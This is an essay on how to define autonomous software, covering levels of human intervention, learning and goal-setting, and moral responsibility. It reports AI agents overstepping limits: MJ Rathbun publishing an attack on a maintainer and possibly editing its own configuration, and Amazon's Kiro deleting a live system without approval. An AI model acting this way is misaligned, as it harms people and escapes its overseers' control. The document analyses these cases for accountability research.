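# Defining autonomy in software: human intervention, and harm for which no human is morally responsible

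## What do "autonomous" and "morally responsible" mean?

Autonomous software acts, in some sense, on its own. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and journalists apply the word "autonomous" to driverless cars, weapons, trading programs and AI agents (programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or posting to websites), but they disagree about what it means. Some mean that no human is directing the software. Others mean something about the program itself, for instance that it learns or picks its own goals. Another proposal is that an algorithm is autonomous if it can cause harm for which no human is morally responsible. The choice of definition matters because people often use the word after something has gone wrong, when they want to know who is at fault.

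A case from February 2026 shows how the disagreement arises. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, turned down a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. An 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The Decoder reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, apologised, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it went up. The operator said he sent the agent little more than replies of five to ten words, often telling it to answer people itself and not to ask him.

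In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The 75% covers two possibilities. In one, the operator wrote the combative lines in the agent's configuration file, such as "Don't stand down", and the attack was a predictable result of his negligence or apathy. In the other, the agent added such lines itself, since the file included an invitation to make changes. So someone could accept that nobody told the agent to write the piece and still blame the operator, as did one reader of the blog who compared him to a man who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it.

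### Automated and autonomous

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite set of steps that turns inputs into outputs and is precise enough for a machine to follow. A program is one or more algorithms written in a language that a computer can run. A neural network is also an algorithm when it runs, but most of the numbers that determine what it does come from training on data rather than from a programmer.

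Most algorithms automate something. Cruise control, for example, works the throttle to hold a speed the driver picks, while the driver keeps steering and watching the road. A driverless car has to decide when to brake, which lane to take and what to do about a mattress on the motorway. Almost everyone would call cruise control automated and the driverless car autonomous. In its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, the German research institute bidt distinguishes autonomous systems by the complexity of their task as well as the absence of human control, since fire alarms and airbags also act without human control. The task is so open-ended that no programmer can write down in advance what the system should do in each situation, so even its developers cannot always predict what it will do.

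Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio distinguished automated from autonomous programs differently in 2017, in a proposal that *The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes up. They call a program automated if its whole execution is settled beforehand, and autonomous if its execution depends on data it receives from its surroundings as it runs. By that test, a car factory whose robots can work around a missing part is autonomous, even if it only ever makes cars. But the test seems too broad, because it also counts cruise control, which adjusts to the car's speed, and a thermostat, which adjusts to a room's temperature. Excluding these devices because a programmer fixed their rules in advance could also exclude driverless cars, since training can fix the rule a car follows before it is ever driven.

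In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) agree with the International Committee of the Red Cross that there is no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. They treat autonomy as a sliding scale, with mechanical devices at one end and full moral agents at the other. This is probably the right way to think about the engineering, but it leaves open what the scale measures. Including full moral agents also brings in a second meaning of "autonomous", which has very little to do with avoiding obstacles.

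### Running without direction, and giving oneself a law

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". It began as a political term for the self-determination of Greek city-states, as *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) notes. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant applied it to persons. For Kant, a person is autonomous when she obeys a law that she has imposed on herself. He used "heteronomy" for taking one's law from outside, such as from a religious precept, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Autonomy in this sense does not mean doing as one pleases, because the law must be one that any rational being could will for everyone. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it requires the capacity to assess critically any proposed reason for acting and to act on reasons that do not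 depend on what one happens to want.

Autonomy in the engineering sense requires none of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), autonomy in computer science tends to mean that a system can perform complex tasks in unpredictable environments for long periods without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve its actions or can stop them. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) defines weak autonomy as choosing the means to goals that humans supply, and strong autonomy as the ability to set one's own goals and values. The paper classes Kant's notion as strong autonomy, but it fits there only loosely, since a program could keep setting itself new goals without holding itself to any principle.

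Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that sliding from one sense of "autonomous" to the other does damage. They hold that no current AI system gives itself a moral law, yet people explain accidents as "autonomous behaviour", which draws attention away from human decisions. One of their cases concerns Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. In December 2025 Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' cloud spending. It deleted the live system in order to rebuild it, without seeking anyone's approval, and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" rather than to Kiro's autonomy, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that human choices about training, permissions and deployment led to the deletion. That is true, but human choices lie behind what any software does, and it doesn't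 follow that any of these choices deserves blame, since a person can contribute to an accident without doing anything wrong.

Distrust of the word "autonomous" is common among people who advise companies. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that "treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", and 72% agreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). That figure measures opinion about how firms should manage agents, so a panellist could agree and still think that many agents are autonomous in the engineer's sense.

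The phrase "algorithmic autonomy" can also mislead, because it may refer to the autonomy of people who face algorithms rather than that of the algorithms. Wang and Pea (2024), in *Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI*, use it for people's ability to understand and shape their own interactions with AI systems. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, also write about human autonomy, specifically how automated decisions affect people's power to govern their own lives. A credit score, for example, can reduce a borrower's autonomy even though the score itself is not autonomous in any sense.

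### Causing harm, being to blame and having to pay

Like "autonomous", "responsible" has several meanings. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) helps to distinguish them. John, who works at a gym, presses a button on the wall that he has good reason to believe is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. Suppose also (this is not in the original) that local law makes gyms pay for any injury their machines cause, whoever was at fault.

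John is then causally responsible for the broken arm, because his pressing the button caused it. He is not morally responsible for it, because blaming him would not be fitting. The gym is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay, although it too may have done nothing blameworthy. Software can cause harm, as the treadmill did. People disagree about whether any human involved with the software is to blame, and about who should be legally required to pay.

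Philosophers usually hold that John is blameworthy if and only if he meets two conditions. The control condition requires that he had enough control over what he did, which he would not have had if somebody had shoved him into the button. One standard account defines control as the power to have done otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* starts there. The knowledge condition requires that he foresaw what would happen, or should have. Some philosophers treat knowledge as a part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. This view has some appeal, because a man who thinks he is turning on a light does not, in any useful sense, control a treadmill. It makes little difference whether knowledge counts as a separate condition or as a part of control, as long as both are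 required.

The knowledge condition is the more troublesome of the two. Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some think John is responsible only if he expected that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he expected somebody to get hurt. This matters for software because a developer may well foresee some kind of harm without foreseeing the harm that occurs. Ignorance excuses someone only if they are not to blame for it. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying that the button activates a treadmill, most people would still blame him.

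Some philosophers argue that if blame requires awareness, John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant. Careless people seldom know this. On this strict view, people are to blame much less often than is commonly supposed, and harms for which no human is morally responsible must happen every day without any help from software. Under the more usual standard, reasonable foreseeability, blame depends on what the person could have been expected to foresee.

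If his story is true, MJ Rathbun's operator meets the control condition fairly easily. He could have asked to see posts before they went up, and he could have switched the agent off, but he left it running for six days after the attack appeared. It is less clear that he meets the knowledge condition. Shambaugh remarks on how tame the configuration file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model to misbehave. If a reasonable operator would not have foreseen a smear, blaming this one for the post seems unfair, though he may still deserve blame for leaving the agent running afterward. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be blamed for a harm but no human meets the conditions for responsibility.

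### What counts as harm

On the ordinary comparative view, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Mary's fall harmed her because her arm would not otherwise have broken. The view has well-known problem cases, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes some that involve machines. In one, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to kill everyone anyway. The drone surely harmed the refugees, even though they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

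Another example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. He is better off than if the car had continued straight, but perhaps worse off than if it had alerted him and let him swerve. Beckers and colleagues compare what happened with a default outcome, and accept that people may disagree about what the default should be. The plain comparative view works well enough when it is clear what would have happened otherwise.

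### Defining a thing by what it does

A functional definition identifies a thing by what it does or can bring about, regardless of what it is made of or has inside. Poison is defined this way. Arsenic, cyanide and the toxin in death cap mushrooms have no common ingredient that makes them poisons, but a fairly small amount of any of them can injure or kill whoever swallows it. Gold, by contrast, is defined by its composition, as atoms with 79 protons. Arsenic in a sealed bottle is still poison even if it never hurts anybody, because it could. Whether something is poisonous also depends on the circumstances, such as who eats it. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, for example, but people eat it safely.

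The same word can have definitions of both kinds. Lundgren and Wood give the example of a yellow lab. A geneticist might define it by species, breed and particular genes for coat colour, while a hunter might define it as a dog traditionally used for retrieving shot birds. They think both definitions are fine in the right setting. But changing the kind of definition may change what the word covers, as the hunter's definition also includes golden retrievers.

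Definitions of autonomous software fall into three families. Under intervention-based definitions, software is more autonomous the less humans direct, approve or correct it while it runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and the British standards body BSI (2024) describes it as a scale of human oversight and control. Property-based definitions depend on a feature of the software itself. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which bidt quotes, the test is whether a system can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. The responsibility-based definition identifies autonomous software by its effect, harm for which no human is morally responsible, just as poison is defined by its effect.

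The definitions give different results for MJ Rathbun. If the operator's story is true, the agent was highly autonomous by the intervention-based standard. Under the ISO wording, the result depends largely on whether the agent rewrote its own configuration file and whether doing so counts as changing its goal. Under the responsibility-based definition, it depends on whether an agent in that set-up can cause harm for which no human is morally responsible. The agent could have that capacity even if the operator was at fault this time.

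## Is software autonomous to the degree that humans do not intervene?

Most published definitions of autonomous software are based on human intervention. Engineers, regulators and AI companies like them because an outsider can check whether a system meets them by looking at who pressed which button and when. But people measure intervention in different ways. They may consider how often someone intervenes, whether someone has to, whether someone could, or whether intervening would help. A system can be very autonomous by one measure and hardly autonomous by another.

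### Ten levels for undersea robots

Today's scales derive from a 1978 report that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote for the US Navy about undersea teleoperators, machines that people operate at a distance. Signals travel slowly through water, so an operator on a ship could not easily guide a robot arm movement by movement, and it made sense to let a computer make some of the decisions.

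Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing a decision between a human and a computer. At level 1 the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it picks an action that the human may or may not take. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it tells the human what it will do early enough for the human to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 only if it decides that the human should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

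The step from 5 to 6 is probably the most important in practice. If the human falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Between levels 7 and 9, the computer does the same work and only the reporting changes. So the scale combines who decides with who is told. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined it by separating four kinds of work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. For example, a collision-warning system on an aircraft gathers and analyses information by itself but leaves the pilot to climb or descend.

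### Who watches the road

The best-known descendant is the scale for cars in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The six levels in its April 2021 text divide the work of driving as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when the system can't cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
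| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The change from level 2 to level 3 matters most for accidents, and it is invisible from outside the car. At either level, a car may steer and brake for an hour on the motorway while the driver touches nothing. But the level 2 driver has to keep watching and notice the stopped lorry that the system has failed to detect, while the level 3 driver may look away until the car signals her to take over.

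An SAE level describes the role that the manufacturer designed a driving system to have, not how much the driver intervenes. A level 2 system that runs for 300 miles without the driver intervening is still level 2. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at level 2 in town and level 3 on the motorway. J3016 advises against using the word "autonomous" for driving automation, partly because a car that relies on communication with outside systems is not self-sufficient.

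### Weapons and the EU's AI Act

The US Defense Department uses two categories instead of a series of levels. Its Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the aircraft, however sophisticated the steering is.

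The directive's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and could override. A ship's defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles and fires at them is autonomous even if a sailor is standing next to the off switch, because the gun does not need a human after activation. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, a human's power to stop the machine separates level 6 from level 7.

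The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy to help define what counts as AI. Article 3 defines an AI system as, among other things, a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Act doesn't list the levels or give criteria for distinguishing them.

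In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission read the AI Act's autonomy requirement as excluding only systems that work with full manual human involvement. A program that produces an output by itself after someone types in the inputs is independent enough to qualify. A chatbot that does nothing until someone writes to it easily meets this requirement, and a spreadsheet more or less does too. The Act excludes ordinary software through a separate requirement that an AI system infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs. Whether a system does this depends on how the program works, not on how much people supervise it.

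### Operators, approvers and observers

Scales for AI agents have multiplied since 2025. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, sorts the scales by whether they rank the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. The labels on the last two kinds can be confusing, because the same word may describe the agent on one and the user on the other. On the scale of agent roles that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, "consultant" is a low level, at which the AI takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it. On the scale of user roles, the consultant is the human, and the agent is in charge of the planning.

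That second scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and other frameworks have begun to adopt it, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates agents that companies build for their own use. ARC traces the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank and to the SAE levels. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs everything the agent does. At level 2 the user and agent are collaborators who plan and act together. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only monitor the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* put the coding agent Devin at level 4, based on its public release as of June 2025.

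Autonomy can instead be ranked by what an agent has permission to do. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels by an agent's authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how the humans and AIs work together. An agent's level can change from one job to another, or when the rules for the same job are tightened.

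*Defining AI Agents* reports that no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet. This is hard to reconcile with the observer level. If its operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun was already close to level 5, and nothing technical stopped the operator from sending it no messages at all. Perhaps "fully autonomous" means more than that nobody is directing the agent. If so, a scale based on intervention does not measure the additional requirement.

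### How companies measure intervention

AI companies have started publishing figures on how much their own agents do alone. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, AI was making 91.3% of code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", and the rest make up the 88%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

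"Fully autonomous" here means fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Some threshold is necessary, but under this one a change counts as autonomous if an engineer writes a single five-page instruction, and not if the engineer types "carry on" three times. Each round also counts equally, whether or not the message changed the result.

OpenAI instead measures the share of tasks its agents finish without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours this way. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but only 25% for writing the complex code that runs finished models. These figures measure skill as well as independence, because an agent that works alone but fails the task lowers the rate.

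Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies also track how well people oversee what the agents do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level on Anthropic's chart, level 5, is still at 0%, and that it is a bit unclear what level 5 would look like. One company has 12% of merge requests "fully autonomous", another has 46% of tasks done without help, and Anthropic has 0% at its top level. These figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are the most autonomous, because the three companies are measuring different things.

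Time is a more natural unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models were improving but also that users were learning to trust the agent with more. If that is right, part of the rise came from a change in users, not in the agent. Duration also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, so a 50-minute job might take 20 minutes, and the agent would count as less autonomous because it worked faster. Anthropic's researchers accept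 that duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

The amount of human intervention also depends on the period one counts. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent set to look for ways to speed up one of Google's open-source tools. It ran unattended for 11 hours. In the morning, engineers reviewed six of its optimisations, shipped two and rejected four. No one intervened before the review, so the agent's "level of autonomy" depends on whether the review counts as part of the run.

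### An AI that prescribes acne cream

Software's autonomy can change through changes in how humans review its decisions, as in a pilot scheme in Utah. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla Health announced in October 2026 that it had the state's permission to let an AI issue prescriptions. The AI handles new acne cases without a doctor's visit and can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

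Suppose the company doesn't change the program after the first day, and patients 50, 300 and 3,000 have the same skin and give the same answers. The program does the same calculation for all three and picks the same cream. For patient 50 it is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since it acts if the human approves. For patient 300 it is at level 7, since it acts and then reports. Patient 3,000 is harder to place because the ten levels don't cover sampling, but around level 8 seems fair, since the physician learns only about the cases she samples. The AI has become much more autonomous, although its code has not changed.

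The arrangement around the AI did change, and that arrangement is partly a legal document. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts twelve months and the company must follow a safety protocol that forms part of the contract. The parties can amend the protocol in writing if all of them sign. In principle, then, they could make the AI more autonomous just by signing an amendment.

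Anthropic's researchers reach the same view about coding agents. They call autonomy a characteristic of a deployment and say it depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. So on an intervention-based definition, we can't say whether a program is autonomous until we know how people will use it. I don't think this is a problem for the definition's defenders. Presumably it isn't one for Utah either, since the state is licensing a particular arrangement and wants that arrangement described.

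The user-role scale is also hard to apply in Utah because it isn't obvious who the user is. The state's agreement treats the patients as users, but their role of answering questions and receiving a prescription never changes. The physician's role changes twice, so autonomy rises on this scale only if one ranks the AI by the physician's involvement and ignores the patient's.

Suppose that in the first stage the physician approves all 100 prescriptions without changing any. The number of interventions is 100 if approvals count, but zero if only changes do. A clean record like this is only limited evidence that the AI is safe. If the AI picks a harmful cream for one patient in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that it makes no such choice for the first 500 patients, and the physician would then move on to weekly samples without having seen the problem.

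### Lifts, mines and meeting reminders

Intervention-based definitions have the advantage of relying mostly on observable evidence. Logs record approvals and interruptions, and nobody has to determine what is happening inside a neural network. These definitions also treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which is useful because supervision loosens gradually.

The best-known weakness of definitions based on how rarely humans intervene is that they rank some very simple machines very highly. Lifts once had human operators but now carry passengers all day without them. A factory robot may weld the same joint for months without anyone intervening. If we only count interventions, both are more autonomous than a driverless car whose remote staff occasionally help it around roadworks, though few people would agree with that ranking.

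AI agents can also score as highly autonomous when doing simple tasks. Anthropic's researchers had Claude score almost a million actions by AI agents for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, where a high score means operating independently of human instructions. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and routine checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0, while retrieving patients' medical records for people who asked for them averaged 3.2. The scores are rough, but they are not mistakes, since nobody supervises a program that sends reminders when there is hardly anything to supervise.

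Drafters of definitions tend to deal with such cases by adding exceptions. Once a soldier has armed a land mine, it explodes under whoever steps on it without further intervention by an operator. The Defense Department's directive explicitly excludes mines, though one could argue that they fall outside its definition anyway because a mine doesn't "select" its target.

A better defence is that people should use these scales only to compare systems that do the same job. The SAE levels work well because they compare cars with cars. Driving is hard, so a car that needs less help with it must be able to do more, and the number of interventions is a fair guide to an ability people care about. It is a poor guide when comparing a lift with a car, or a reminder service with a medical database. This defence seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that autonomy is simply the absence of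 intervention, because the difficulty of the job also matters.

### Overseers who don't catch mistakes

The more serious weakness is that a scale recording whether a human is in the loop gives the same result for a careful overseer and for one who clicks "approve" on everything. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, for instance, had a safety driver who failed to watch the road.

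Experiments suggest that she was not unusual. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauges but no aid.

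Expertise only partly protects people from following software's wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. The numbers might be different outside a study, though it isn't obvious that a busy clinic would make anyone more careful.

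Governments have largely ignored this problem in their rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does at least require that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, but people can be aware of a bias without overcoming it.

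The volume of work that AI agents do makes this problem worse. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Among agents run by Anthropic's customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open questions about its approver level.

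Defenders of intervention-based definitions can reply that these objections count only against bad scales, not against the idea itself. A scale could count only effective intervention, so that a system whose overseer approves everything without looking would rank as if he weren't there. Anthropic's researchers argue along these lines that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approving each step. Narayanan similarly thinks that humans can stay in control without taking part in every task, as long as the whole process has enough points at which they can check it.

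Some evidence suggests that people do oversee agents in this way. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, so a count of approvals alone would understate how much they supervised. The engineers who rejected four of the agent's six overnight optimisations were also effective overseers, even though they were not watching while it worked.

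Still, people who interrupt often do not necessarily interrupt well. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Software is also unusually easy to oversee, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, because people can run and test code before release. A physician reviewing a prescription for a patient she has never met has much less information to judge it by.

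Counting only effective intervention also makes the definition less simple. A log records that the physician clicked "approve", but not whether she would have clicked "reject" if the cream had been wrong. Finding that out requires testing her. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and recording how many the screeners spot. Nolla Health could similarly add deliberately bad prescriptions to the physician's queue. Effectiveness can therefore be measured, with effort, but the result would apply only to one overseer and one kind of mistake, and it might vary with the time of day.

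An effective overseer knows enough to recognise a mistake and has enough power to prevent or undo it. These requirements are close to the knowledge and control conditions for moral responsibility. The more carefully defenders specify which interventions count, the more their scale measures whether some human could fairly be blamed.

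## Is autonomy a property of the software itself?

The acne-prescribing AI in Utah became more autonomous between patient 50 and patient 3,000 without any change to its code. Definitions that treat autonomy as a property of the software rule this out, because under them two identical copies of a program are equally autonomous wherever people use them. Supporters of these definitions disagree about which feature of the program matters. Their definitions range from one loose enough to cover alarm clocks to one strict enough to exclude every existing program.

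### Changing without a prompt

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders give the least demanding definition. They call a system autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus. A state is the condition the system is in, such as the number on a calculator's display. A basic calculator is not autonomous, because its display changes only when someone presses a key. A calendar program that shows a reminder at nine o'clock is autonomous, because it does so without anyone touching it. So is a calculator that switches itself off after ten idle minutes.

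But the computer's clock triggered the reminder by reaching nine. If the clock is outside the calendar program, the program was responding to a stimulus. Floridi and Sanders accept this. They think it makes no sense to ask whether a system is autonomous before choosing a level of abstraction, which is a list of the features to observe and the values each can take.

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, also from 2004, explains the idea with everyday examples. A taster describes a wine by qualities such as colour and acidity, a buyer by its maker, vintage and price, and the owner of a cellar by its serving temperature and how many bottles are left. All three descriptions are correct, but each answers questions that the others can't. Similarly, a driver in Rome needs only three values for a traffic light (red, amber and green), while someone building the light needs to know wavelengths.

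Whether something is autonomous can therefore depend on how it is described. If the list of features leaves out gravity and air resistance, a swinging pendulum changes its state by itself and appears autonomous. Once gravity is included, the pendulum is a weight responding to a pull. Floridi and Sanders say that an agent must be autonomous, interactive (it responds to stimuli) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Software that learns meets all three conditions for a customer who can't see the code, so the customer can count it as an agent. A programmer who reads the code finds that the software is only following rules, so for the programmer it is neither adaptable nor an agent.

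This explains some disagreements. A salesman who says a product makes its own decisions and an engineer who says it only executes code may be observing different things. But anyone assigning blame for a harm still has to decide which level to use. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, contrasts the user's level with the designer's. It argues that if a program works from a table it cannot modify, the designer is fully responsible for what it does, however independent it looks to the user. That seems too strong, because a designer could know every entry in a large table without foreseeing what the entries would do in combination.

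A simpler objection is that defining autonomy as change without a stimulus also includes too much. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that tornadoes also act without human help. Floridi and Sanders can reply that a tornado is not an agent because it is not adaptable, but their definition of autonomy, taken alone, still covers tornadoes and many other things that nobody would think of as governing themselves.

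### Learning from experience

Under a stricter test, a program's autonomy depends on where its behaviour comes from. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge "rather than on its own percepts and learning processes". Percepts are what the agent takes in through its sensors or other inputs. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage.

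Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s from about 300 matchboxes, passes this test. It learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position on the board and contained coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removed the beads that Menace had played. After a win or a draw, the operator added more beads of the same colours, which made those moves more likely. After enough games, Menace rarely lost.

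Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly fails the learning criterion because its engineers, with help from grandmasters, built in most of its chess knowledge. By that criterion, the matchboxes are more autonomous than Deep Blue, even though a person had to carry out every step for them. A definition based on human intervention would rank Deep Blue as more autonomous.

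The level of description matters here too. An observer can't tell from one game that Menace learns, but can see it improve over two hundred. Someone who looks in the boxes sees beads going in and out according to a rule that never changes.

It is also unclear whether a program has to keep learning to count as autonomous. A driverless car may follow a rule that came from training without learning anything on the road. The car is autonomous if past learning is enough, but if a program has to learn while in use, the car may be less autonomous than a spam filter that adjusts every time its owner moves a message out of the junk folder. Language models are hard to classify for a different reason. Much of what they can do comes from text that other people wrote, which is neither their designers' knowledge nor, in any ordinary sense, their own experience.

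Still, the learning criterion is relevant to blame, because a programmer who wrote every rule can usually foresee what a program will do better than one who trained it on data. The difference is only one of degree, since large programs written by hand also have bugs that their programmers did not foresee.

### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

Under many definitions, humans can set the goal, but autonomous software must work out how to reach it. A 2017 report from acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. bidt quotes this alongside a similar definition from the US standards agency NIST, which defines an unmanned vehicle's autonomy as its own ability to sense, plan and act to achieve the goals its operators assign.

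The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took much the same view in 2016. *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) quotes a passage from its report in which the board calls a system automated if it follows rules that permit no deviation, and autonomous only if it can put together different courses of action and select among them. By this test, a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages is automated, while a driverless taxi is autonomous because the passenger supplies only the destination. The board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so in places it preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

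The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has a stricter requirement that the system be able to change its goal or intended domain of use without outside control. The driverless taxi does not meet this requirement, since it can choose a route but cannot decide to deliver parcels instead, or to start working in a city its makers never intended it for.

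A program that meets the definition is harder to find. A plausible candidate is an AI agent that can rewrite the file stating its purpose, as MJ Rathbun apparently could. Suppose an agent meant to fix bugs in scientific software rewrites its purpose as campaigning against people who reject its fixes. If it can do this without anyone reviewing or approving the change, it seems to meet the definition.

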